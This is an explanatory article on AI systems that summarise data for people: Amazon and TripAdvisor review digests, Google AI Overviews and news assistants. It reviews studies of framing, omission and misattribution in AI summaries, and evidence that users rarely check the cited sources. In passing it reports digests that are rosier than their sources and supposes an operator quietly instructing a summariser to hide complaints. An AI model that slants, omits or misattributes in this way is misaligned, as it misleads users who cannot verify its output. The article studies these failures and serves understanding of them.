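# AI Between People and Data: Verification, Manipulation and Personal Autonomy

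## What does it mean for AI to stand between people and data?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between a person and the source data it works from, such as records, documents, reviews, images or measurements. It determines which parts of the data the person sees, in what words and in what order. Most current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that such models now curate the information people receive and often replace web searches. They also recall an older point from philosophy, that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on what other people tell them. Depending on an intermediary is therefore not new, but what an AI intermediary does to the data is a newer question, which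 an ordinary purchase can illustrate.

### From several hundred reviews to one purchase

A shopper on Amazon is considering a camera with several hundred reviews. The review section starts with a short paragraph that begins "Customers say". An AI system wrote it, as part of a feature Amazon introduced in 2023. There are five steps between the reviews and the purchase: selecting material from the reviews, condensing it, wording the summary, placing it on the screen, and the shopper deciding whether to buy.

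Selection follows rules set by the operator, which is the company or body that runs the intermediary and can change its instructions, training or layout. Amazon says its system draws only on written reviews from purchases it has verified, and produces a highlight only where several customers share an opinion. Both rules are sensible, but they can exclude useful information. For an experiment on these digests in *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected Amazon reviews of a camera. In one review, a photographer describes a shutter that jammed in the middle of a shoot, after the warranty had run out. If no other buyer mentions a jam, the complaint cannot appear in the digest, even though buyers would want to know about a rare and expensive fault.

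App stores make similar choices. The German technology site heise online reports in *App Store* that Apple's system filters out spam, insults and fraud before it summarises an app's reviews. Apple says the system then favours popular topics and gives low priority to experiences outside the app, such as food quality in a review of a delivery service.

Condensation loses the most information. Apple allows its digest between 100 and 300 characters. At any length, a summary tends to leave out how many people made each claim and what their circumstances were. "Customers find the battery weak" may stand for four buyers or for forty, and they may all have been filming in the cold. Amazon restores some of this information by letting shoppers click on a feature to see how many reviews mention it favourably and unfavourably, with snippets. The operator sets the length, but what the summary keeps depends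 partly on the model, in ways that nobody may have chosen. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) gives the example of a review that begins with praise and ends with criticism. A model that relies too heavily on the opening passes on only the praise, and the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

An AI's wording can frame the data it describes. Framing means presenting the same facts with a different emphasis or tone, which can change the reader's judgement. *Framing Matters* (2026) traces the idea to work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman around 1980. For example, "most guests slept well" and "some guests complained of noise" can both be true of one hotel. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the AI digests of 905 hotels on TripAdvisor with 96,630 of their guest reviews.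 On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the digests averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The digests also varied less than the reviews, so a mediocre hotel looked closer to a good one. Some of the gap in sentiment may come from the measuring tool, which adds up the emotionally charged words in a text and compresses the total towards 1, so a dense paragraph of praise scores close to the maximum. But the gap was wider for poorly rated hotels, whose digests would not have been dense with praise if they had included the guests' complaints.

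Quan and Shen suspect that the prose is rosy because developers train models to be helpful and safe, though they did not test this. Some companies make their summaries positive by design. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, slides for a US Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026, Choi, Ghose and colleagues sort companies by the summaries they publish. Amazon and Apple's App Store give strengths and weaknesses, while the used-car dealer CarMax and the electronics shop Newegg give only the positive points. Shoppers who move between these sites would have to notice the difference on their own.

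The operator also decides where to place the AI digest, and placement can change how much the digest influences people. Wang and colleagues showed 278 people in the United States four products, including the camera, and asked for their opinion again after each new piece of information. They randomly assigned people to see the AI digest either before or after a set of four customer reviews. The digest moved people's attitudes about half a point further, on a five-point scale, when it came first. The reviews had about the same effect in either position, so the novelty of whatever comes first does not explain the result. The researchers had altered Amazon's digests to make each one wholly favourable or wholly unfavourable, and participants only imagined buying the product for a friend. A real digest is usually more measured and may well have a smaller effect.

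Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of the first piece of information on the judgement that follows. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) distinguishes it from primacy, the tendency to remember best what came first, and points out that a summary at the top of a search page could produce both.

The shopper makes the decision, and can still scroll down to the reviews or ask Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, about them. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes the assistant as another way into the same data. The risk at this point is automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output with too little checking, or missing what the system fails to report. The shutter is an example of the second error, which is harder to guard against because there is no false statement to catch. People may also misjudge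 what has influenced them. In roughly 28% of cases in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful although the digest had shifted their rating further. Some of that mismatch may not be misjudgment, since being helpful and being influential are different things.

### Other intermediaries

Review digests are a mild case. The same five steps occur in systems with very different source data:

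- Search summaries draw on several web pages and answer a query above the links.
- Meeting notes turn an hour of recorded talk into a list of decisions and tasks. A doubt that someone raised and then dropped may not make the list.
- Police report software drafts an officer's narrative from body-camera video.
- Plain-language database tools translate a question into a formal query, run it and put the result into a sentence. A user who cannot read the query cannot tell which records it counted.
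- Image descriptions give a blind user a few sentences in place of a picture.
- Software agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a program's code, report on their own work. Here the system that summarises the record also produced it.

These cases differ a good deal in how hard it is to verify the output, that is, to compare it with the source data or independent evidence. The shopper can do this in a few minutes, but the blind user may need another person's help.

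### From a ranked list to a composed answer

People relied on intermediaries before AI, so AI has not replaced direct contact with the facts. Editors chose front pages, librarians chose which books to buy, and search engines ranked pages long before they composed answers. People have also long relied on encyclopaedias, abstracts and briefing notes, and few of them checked the footnotes.

When AI stands between people and data, the main change is that the system compares the sources instead of the reader. A ranked list keeps sources separate and in their authors' own words, so the reader can see when two pages contradict each other. In a composed answer, the contradiction appears only if the system includes it. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes AI systems as combining search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which leaves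 people fewer occasions to judge how far to trust the result. It adds that fluent language can make a system seem more authoritative without making it any more accountable.

AI answers are also harder to check for slant than an editor's choices. Anyone who suspects a newspaper of slant can read the same newspaper, but an AI may compose an answer for only one person and one question, so an outsider has to collect many answers to find a pattern. The operator can change the answers for everyone by changing an instruction. Some readers may still benefit from a composed answer, since someone who would have opened only the top link may learn from a good summary that the sources disagree.

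### Where the idea comes from

Before chatbots were common, researchers already called part of this AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. Their leading example was Gmail's suggested replies, which tended to be more cheerful than what people would have written. They proposed classifying such systems by how much of the message the AI changes, the medium, the goal, how independently the AI acts, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver. Most systems at the time worked for senders, but the researchers expected tools for receivers to follow.

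The definition only partly fits the review digest. An AI system does rework what reviewers wrote for shoppers, but it is hard to say which communicator the system acts for, because the reviewers did not ask for it and the shopper did not choose its rules. Hancock and colleagues also exclude assistants such as Siri, because they represent no other person, and news feeds, because a definition that covered every ranking algorithm would be too broad to guide research.

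In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, an essay based on a 2023 lecture at Stanford, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses the term "algorithmic intermediaries" for the computational systems through which people now connect, including social media, online shops, search engines and generative AI. These systems shape what people can do to one another and what they come to believe and want. When Lazar writes that an intermediary exercises power, he generally means that it enables those who design or deploy it to do so. He expected AI-generated summaries to replace ranked lists, to the point where people would deal more with summaries of what others had written than with the writers themselves.

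Lazar does not count a statistical model that a judge consults before granting bail as an algorithmic intermediary, because the model analyses data and does not carry communication between people. This definition is too narrow for questions about data. When an analyst asks an AI system about a spreadsheet of river levels, the system is not connecting the analyst to another person, but it still selects, condenses and words what the analyst learns, and an operator still controls how it does so.

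### Who is in whose loop?

Companies and public bodies often answer worries about AI by promising a human in the loop, a person whose job is to review, correct or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that many systems described this way actually have AI in the loop. With a human in the loop, the AI decides and a person corrects it. In a video recommender, for example, people may flag an unsuitable clip, but the software uses their feedback and chooses what to show. With AI in the loop, a person decides and the AI assists. The paper's example is a physician who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury. The system suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or answer that the pain has to come first, and would be treating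 patients whether or not the system existed.

The distinction affects what counts as success. Designers can judge a recommender by its accuracy. Natarajan and colleagues argue that a system that assists a person must also be judged by how the person interprets its output and by the final result, such as the patient's health. By that standard, a review digest could summarize its reviews with perfect accuracy and still fail if its position on the page led people to buy the wrong camera.

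Real cases are harder to sort. The shopper makes the decision, so the digest looks like an example of AI in the loop. An officer who corrects an AI-drafted police report is a human in the loop, but a prosecutor who later relies on that report is making a decision with AI in the loop, possibly without knowing it.

The physician example also has a gap when applied to intermediaries, because the physician knew the patient before the system offered anything, while the shopper may know the camera only through the digest. A person who decides from what a system has selected has less control than the label suggests. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that automation bias can persist even when a person keeps formal authority, because the system shifts the person's attention and confidence before they judge. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) raises a similar concern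 about government, where systems that retrieve, rank, summarise and draft can come to hold practical power while officials still sign the documents.

### Influence, manipulation and autonomy

Every summary selects and frames, even an honest one, so this kind of influence is not in itself manipulation. Manipulation can be roughly defined as influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers disagree about how to draw the line. Autonomy, also roughly, is forming beliefs and making choices by one's own reasons and values. It can shrink even when nobody is manipulating anyone. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a survey of research on human-computer interaction, lists manipulation as a concern alongside automation that removes people from important decisions and a gradual handover of responsibility that leaves them disengaged.

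The jammed shutter might be missing from the paragraph because only one buyer complained and Amazon's published rule requires several. The shopper then loses useful information, but can learn the rule and allow for it. The complaint might instead be missing because an operator quietly instructed its system to leave out complaints about expensive cameras. That omission would serve the operator's sales, and the shopper would have no reason to look for the missing complaint. The paragraph could read the same in both cases, and nobody could tell which had happened without checking the reviews and the instructions.

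## How faithful are AI summaries to their sources?

An AI summary is faithful to the extent that it keeps the content, balance and tone of its source. Researchers have checked AI summaries of news, product reviews and search results against their sources thousands of times, and they report error rates from about 3% to 45%. The rates differ largely because the studies count different things as errors.

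### Four kinds of departure

Alessa and colleagues gave AI models Amazon reviews, including one of a Samsung tablet. The reviewer likes the price and the apps, finds the tablet light and often very fast, and enjoys it "most of the time". But it has too little storage, the connection sometimes fails, and the reviewer is sending it back.

A summary could depart from this review in four ways. It could say something false, such as that the reviewer kept the tablet. It could omit something important, such as the return. It could change the tone, making a mixed review read like a plain complaint. Or it could get the attribution wrong, for instance by presenting one buyer's opinion as what "customers" think, or by giving no source.

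False statements are the easiest to catch, because a checker can compare a single sentence with the source. A summary can also omit facts or change the tone even when every sentence in it is true. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, summarised a tablet review by saying that the reviewer enjoyed the apps and customisation, then listing the storage, the connection, the battery and the return. All of this is in the review, but the summary left out the price, the speed and the weight, and did not mention that the connection fails only from time to time.

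A summary like this can mislead because readers assume it has the same proportions as its source. If most of the summary is about faults, they will assume that most of the review was too. If it doesn't mention a return, they will assume there was none.

News summaries have the same problem. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compare two one-sentence summaries of a BBC article. The human-written one reports a study's finding that some burgers and sausages sold in South Africa were donkey, water buffalo or goat meat. An AI system wrote instead that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products that contain animals. Pastorino and Moosavi say both can be compatible with the facts. But the AI's sentence sounds more alarming, omits the study, and loses the finding, since all meat comes from animals.

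### News answers rated by journalists

The best-known figures on AI and news come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Thirty core questions came from real audiences, and each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

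The broadcasters' journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions. The German international broadcaster DW (2025), which took part, reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. The broadcasters collected more than 3,000 answers, and the main results cover 2,709 answers to the core questions.

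The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says in its title that they do so "45% of the time". That overstates the result, because an answer could have a significant sourcing issue for giving no sources, even if its facts were right. The 20% figure for accuracy issues is closer to what most people would understand by misrepresenting the news. Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%, and the sourcing figure would be about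 18% instead of 31%.

Poor attribution can mislead readers and damage trust in the news source. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as fact. It credited the answer to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

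The error rate also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants had the most trouble with stories that were changing quickly or that required separating facts from opinions. A set of questions with more settled facts would have produced a much lower overall rate than 45%.

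The study's design has other limits. The raters were journalists judging how AI companies used the work of the journalists' own employers, who want more control over that use and more regulation. Hiding the assistants' names keeps raters from favouring one, but it does not stop them from being strict with all of them. Nobody rated answers written by people, so the study cannot show whether a hurried human researcher would have done better. The questions asked for one broadcaster's material, which may also have made good sourcing harder than it is for an ordinary question.

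The companies have since replaced the models. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gives the October 2025 figures.

### Measuring tone and emphasis

Rating thousands of answers by hand is slow, so Alessa and colleagues automated the comparison. They had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, one text at a time, and calculated two scores.

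The framing score is the share of summaries whose sentiment differs from the source's. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labels each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Suppose it labels five reviews positive, positive, neutral, negative and neutral, and their summaries positive, neutral, neutral, negative and negative. The labels differ for the second and fifth reviews, so the score is two out of five, or 40%. The score counts all changes equally, so a change from positive to neutral adds as much as a change from negative to positive.

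The primacy score is the share of summaries that rely too heavily on the opening of the source. The researchers divide each source into three equal parts and calculate how similar the summary is in meaning to each part, with higher numbers for closer matches. They flag a summary if its similarity to the first third exceeds its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. For example, they would flag a summary that scores 0.88 for the beginning and 0.81 for the middle, but not one that scores 0.86 and 0.83. If these were the only two summaries, the primacy score would be 50%. The calculation leaves out the last third, where some reviewers put their verdict.

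*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports an average framing score of 26.42% and an average primacy score of 10.12% in its published version. The first version, from July 2025, reported 21.86% and 5.94%. The averages rose because the researchers added two newer models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B, which did worse than the original four. These two changed the sentiment in 42% and 46% of their interview summaries.

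All six models were small or old. Five are open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the sixth is GPT-3.5-turbo. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

The lower framing scores also need some caution because the labelling is imperfect. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary of that review were independent, the two labels would disagree in about 15% of cases even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the original four models scored between 14.5% and 16% on the Amazon reviews. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to classify will often have a summary that is too, so the real error is likely below 15%. Labelling mistakes could still account for a good part of those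 three scores, but for much less of a score above 40%.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the tablet review neutral and its summary negative, so the summary was counted as changing the framing. But the reviewer was returning the tablet, and a reader could reasonably call the review negative too, in which case the framing didn't change.

A peer reviewer objected more broadly that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising, and that not every choice is a harmful bias. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a product review should keep the writer's verdict, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor accepted the point about reviews but not the one about interviews, because there would be no reason to summarise an interview if every part mattered equally. The editor seems right, so the framing score is easier to interpret for product reviews, where the models also did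 better.

Quan and Shen found that TripAdvisor's digests were rosier than the guests' reviews, but in the first version of Alessa and colleagues' paper, the most common change in the Amazon summaries was from positive to neutral, so the models toned down praise more often than they added it. TripAdvisor condenses many reviews into one digest, whereas the models in the Amazon study summarised single reviews. The Amazon reviews were also unusually long, because the researchers picked the longest ones that would fit into every model. A bias in one product may therefore not appear in another, even if both run on similar models.

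### Attempts to correct the bias

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce these biases and the models' errors in judging news. Some helped with one problem and made another worse. One method summarises each third of a review separately, at equal length, and joins the results. With Llama-3-8B, it raised the average similarity between summaries of Amazon reviews and the full reviews from 0.84 to 0.91, but the primacy score also rose, from 7% to 15%.

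Another method makes the model less likely to choose negative words. It lowered Llama-3-8B's framing score from 14.5% to 13.6%, a very small improvement, and raised its primacy score to 18.4%. It is also a questionable fix for review summaries, because shoppers need to know about a product's faults.

Telling the model to stay neutral and cover the whole text had mixed results. On the interviews, it lowered Llama-3-8B's framing score from 21.9% to 21.0%. On the Amazon reviews, it raised the score of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 14.9% to 24.0%. The clearest improvements were for Phi-3-mini, which had the worst framing score of the original four models on the Amazon reviews. Several methods cut that score from 34.5% to about 23%. An operator would have to test a remedy on its own model and data before relying on it.

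### What a wrongly positive summary does to a buyer

The published paper added a test with readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that the researchers recruited them online and had them choose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product.

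People chose the product in about 84% of cases after reading a summary, and in about 52% after reading the original review. The paper describes this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. After reading a summary, people were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

The effect is large, but the researchers chose summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The first version of the paper reported that mistake in only about 4% of the Amazon summaries. The test used hypothetical choices and did not include accurate AI summaries, or human summaries with the same mistake. It shows that people choose to buy more often when a summary makes a review seem more positive than it is, but not that AI summaries in general raise sales by a third.

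Some press coverage confused a third result with these two. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* says that the AI hallucinated, or made things up, 60% of the time when asked about the products. That figure comes from a separate task about political news. The models had to judge from memory whether reports of events after their training were true, so the figure does not measure faithfulness to a source.

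### Do people frame the news less?

Unlike Alessa and colleagues, Pastorino and Moosavi compared AI models with human summarisers, using one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They took 15,499 summaries from 27 AI systems and had three OpenAI models vote on whether each was "framed", meaning it pushed a particular interpretation through its emphasis, omissions or wording. A linguistics expert labelled 320 of the summaries as a check, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases.

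The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had flagged as framed and in 16.3% of those they had not. Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the totals. If the models flag 60 of 100 summaries, for example, the corrected estimate is 60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163, or about 53%.

Human writers framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science, by this measure. Larger AI models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often framed a higher share than humans did on both topics. Smaller models often framed a lower share, but Pastorino and Moosavi put this down partly to poor writing, since a garbled sentence may not convey any interpretation.

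Framing is common in human summaries too, so the models differ from people in degree. Training seems to matter, since systems with extra training on the BBC's own summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without it. This difference suggests that compression alone does not cause the slant.

However, the labels describe only the summary. If the BBC article already had a slant, a faithful summary would probably count as framed, and the benchmark could not tell whether the model had added the slant. Framed texts also tended to be longer, which may explain a little of the gap between models. These models, which range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are also old by now.

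### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

The most useful evidence on a current system comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which examines the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. The study covered 55,393 trending American queries sent to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

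Xu and colleagues used an AI model to break the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and to compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. They then checked a sample of 100 verdicts by hand and agreed with 98. The results were:

| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages clearly support the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
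| The cited pages do not mention it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, allowing for rounding. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so more than half of overviews (58%) had at least one claim without proper support. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

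The true error rate is probably lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim from a cited YouTube video could look unsupported. If every missing or contradicted claim in an overview that cites such a site were correct, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

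Overviews on health did best, with support for 94.8% of claims, followed by politics at 93.7%. But more than half of the queries were about sports, so the overall average may not reflect the searches that matter most to people.

Xu and colleagues label a claim "omitted" when the overview makes it but the cited pages do not mention it. The label can be confusing. The study did not check whether overviews left out important warnings from those pages, and it did not measure tone.

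A faithful summary can still be wrong if its source is wrong, so the credibility of the sources also matters. Studies conflict on whether AI answers cite more credible sources than traditional search results do. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, across 243 countries. They found that Google's AI answers cited more low-credibility sources, and fewer high-credibility ones, than its traditional results did. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with the sources cited in AI overviews averaging 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, against 0.65 for the other results on the first page.

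Google may have improved its choice of sources between the two studies, but the studies also used different queries and methods. Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad categories, while Xu and colleagues used a continuous score. In the 2026 data, social media, video and forum sites made up 41% of the ordinary results and 14% of the sources in overviews, so the overviews were compared with a weak set of results. Neither study settles the question for searches in general.

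Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the credibility of an overview's sources and the share of its claims that those sources supported. Better sources would therefore not necessarily make the summaries more faithful, since a model can misreport credible sources too.

### Is the problem shrinking?

False statements are probably becoming less common. The BBC provides the most direct comparison over time. In its first study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant issue. When it repeated the study a few months later as part of the EBU project, 37% of the answers it assessed did. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% compared with 3%, so they did not improve by avoiding difficult ones.

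The Google audit is consistent with this, since cited pages contradicted fewer than 3% of claims. Aral and colleagues mention an earlier audit of several AI systems, checked by clinicians, in which even a top system's sources did not support about 30% of its claims. In Google's health overviews in 2026, about 5% of claims were unsupported. The systems, questions and methods differed, so the two figures do not measure a trend, but some of the gap probably reflects real progress.

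Attribution is still a weak point. It was the largest problem in the EBU and BBC study. In Google's overviews, claims that no cited page mentioned were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted. Some of the unsupported claims may well be true, but readers cannot confirm them by following the links.

There is no good evidence that summaries have improved on tone or omission. The newer models that Alessa and colleagues added did worse on both tone and emphasis than the older ones, although the newer models were still small, and comparable results for the leading models of 2026 are lacking. These problems may also persist longer because they are harder to test for. A developer can automatically check whether a page supports a claim and train a model to do better, but checking for omissions requires a judgement about what the reader needed to know. A digest that left out the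 camera's jammed shutter could score 100% on the test that Xu and colleagues used, as long as everything it included was in the reviews.

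## Do people still check the sources, and what follows if they do not?

Readers could catch many of the unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews by opening the cited pages, but click records suggest that very few open them. Skipping the sources may be a sensible use of time or a serious weakness, depending on what readers would have learned from them and on how the operator behaves when it expects nobody to check.

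### What happens to clicks when Google answers first

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran in January and February 2026 and reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension also removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google's normal pages, and a third group got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query.

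In results revised in June, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that an overview, when it appeared, cut clicks on organic results (unpaid links to other websites) by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without such a click by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches people made did not change.

Both percentages are relative changes. *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, gives the underlying rates. On searches that triggered an overview, people made 0.62 organic clicks per search when the extension hid it and 0.37 when they saw it. The share of these searches without a click rose from 54% to 73%, so more than half would have ended without a visit to another website anyway. Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches, which puts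 the loss of clicks across all searches at roughly 16%.

The comparison looks sound. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. More than 95% of participants noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. The effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. However, Google chooses the position, and the queries may have differed in other ways too.

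After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. People who had seen overviews gave about the same ratings as people who had not. Those without overviews evidently did not miss them, but this does not show that overviews are useless. The ratings covered two weeks of searching, most of it without overviews, and someone who got an answer ten seconds sooner might not rate Google any higher. The ratings also do not measure whether people ended up with correct answers.

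The sample in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) also has limits. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 people when they registered the trial, and they studied only desktop computers. The AI Mode results are much weaker evidence, because many people in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, and their satisfaction was more than a point lower on a five-point scale.

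An earlier observational study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. They clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

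Pew's method could have missed some clicks on sources. The researchers collected the pages again in April instead of recording them as people saw them, and they counted only the first three sources in each overview. On a phone, an overview may show no sources until the user taps a button. But the experiment also suggests that few people click on sources, since Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks. If "all clicks" means clicks on pages with an overview, that is about three clicks on a cited source per hundred searches.

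### Google's objections

When Pew first published its figures in July 2025, Google dismissed them as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The criticism has some merit, because overviews appear more often for questions and long queries, and people may click less on those anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, and the difference remained, but such adjustments can miss other factors. The experiment avoids this problem because the extension hid overviews at random. It found a drop in clicks of about 40%, compared with nearly half in Pew's data, so any bias in Pew's comparison was probably modest.

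Google also argues that the lost clicks were not worth much. According to PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study*, Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products, says that readers who only wanted to skim a headline now get it from the overview, while those who want to spend ten minutes on a long article will still open it.

Agarwal and Sen found evidence against the idea that overviews mainly remove worthless visits. If they did, the remaining visits should have been longer and more engaged than visits by people who saw no overviews. But the groups did not differ meaningfully in how long people stayed on the page, how often they went back to the results, or how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything. Time on a page is a noisy measure, so the study could have missed a small difference.

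### Why a missing click is not always a missing check

These studies measured visits to websites, and only some visits are for verification. Before overviews, people clicked on a result mostly to get an answer, and someone who opened one page and believed it had not verified anything. The 39.8% drop therefore measures the decline in reading sources and is only weak evidence of a decline in checking.

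Readers can also check without clicking. The ordinary results still appear below the overview, and the line or two shown from each may be enough to confirm a date or a name. Some people run a second search, which Pew counted separately from a click. Others already know enough to recognise a wrong answer, or can try the answer out, as with a keyboard shortcut. For a question such as an actor's age, a wrong answer may matter too little to be worth the time it takes to check.

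Pew's 1% is the closest figure to a rate of checking, and even that includes people who opened a source because they wanted to read more. Some answers also have no sources to open. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers displayed references 92% of the time on most topics but only 50% on Covid.

People who open fewer sources probably catch fewer errors. A person who opens a page for any reason may notice that it is four years old, that a company selling the product wrote it, or that the next paragraph qualifies the claim. Overviews remove many of these accidental checks. Nobody has measured how many false beliefs result, because neither study recorded whether the overviews were right or what people believed after reading them.

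### Links raise trust even when they lead nowhere

Links make people trust an answer more even if they don't follow them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the answers without references, and another saw the same text with clickable links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale.

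Links raised the average rating by only 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's answers are). More importantly, people in the group with links trusted answers with a faulty link as much as answers without one. For seven of the answers, the researchers prepared a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the group saw some answers with a faulty link and some without.

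Later accounts, including the one by Aral and colleagues, describe this as trust rising even when citations are wrong or made up. That is true, but each altered answer had only one bad link, and its text stayed the same. People might have reacted if all the links had been broken. The inflation question gives more direct evidence that links can raise trust in a wrong answer. Google's AI had recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and had cited an article with "Fight Deflation" in its title. Links significantly raised trust in that answer too.

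Participants paid some attention to the links. They spent about six seconds longer per question when the page had links, but most of the extra time went to the first few questions, and the difference then faded. People whose first answer contained a faulty link trusted it no less. Participants were answering set questions for a flat fee of $2.40, so they had little reason to care whether the answers were right. Someone with more at stake, such as the parent of a sick child, might look more closely.

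In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let participants choose their own questions, which is more realistic than assigning them. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in its answers. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the citations were taken from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer. Citations raised trust overall, but five raised it no more than one. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones, so people did notice something when every citation was irrelevant.

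Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Some of these checks may have been brief, since hovering over a citation was enough to see its web address. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they did not, but it is unclear whether doubt led them to check or checking led them to doubt. The task asked them to rate their trust ten times in a row, which probably prompted more checking than they would do in ordinary life.

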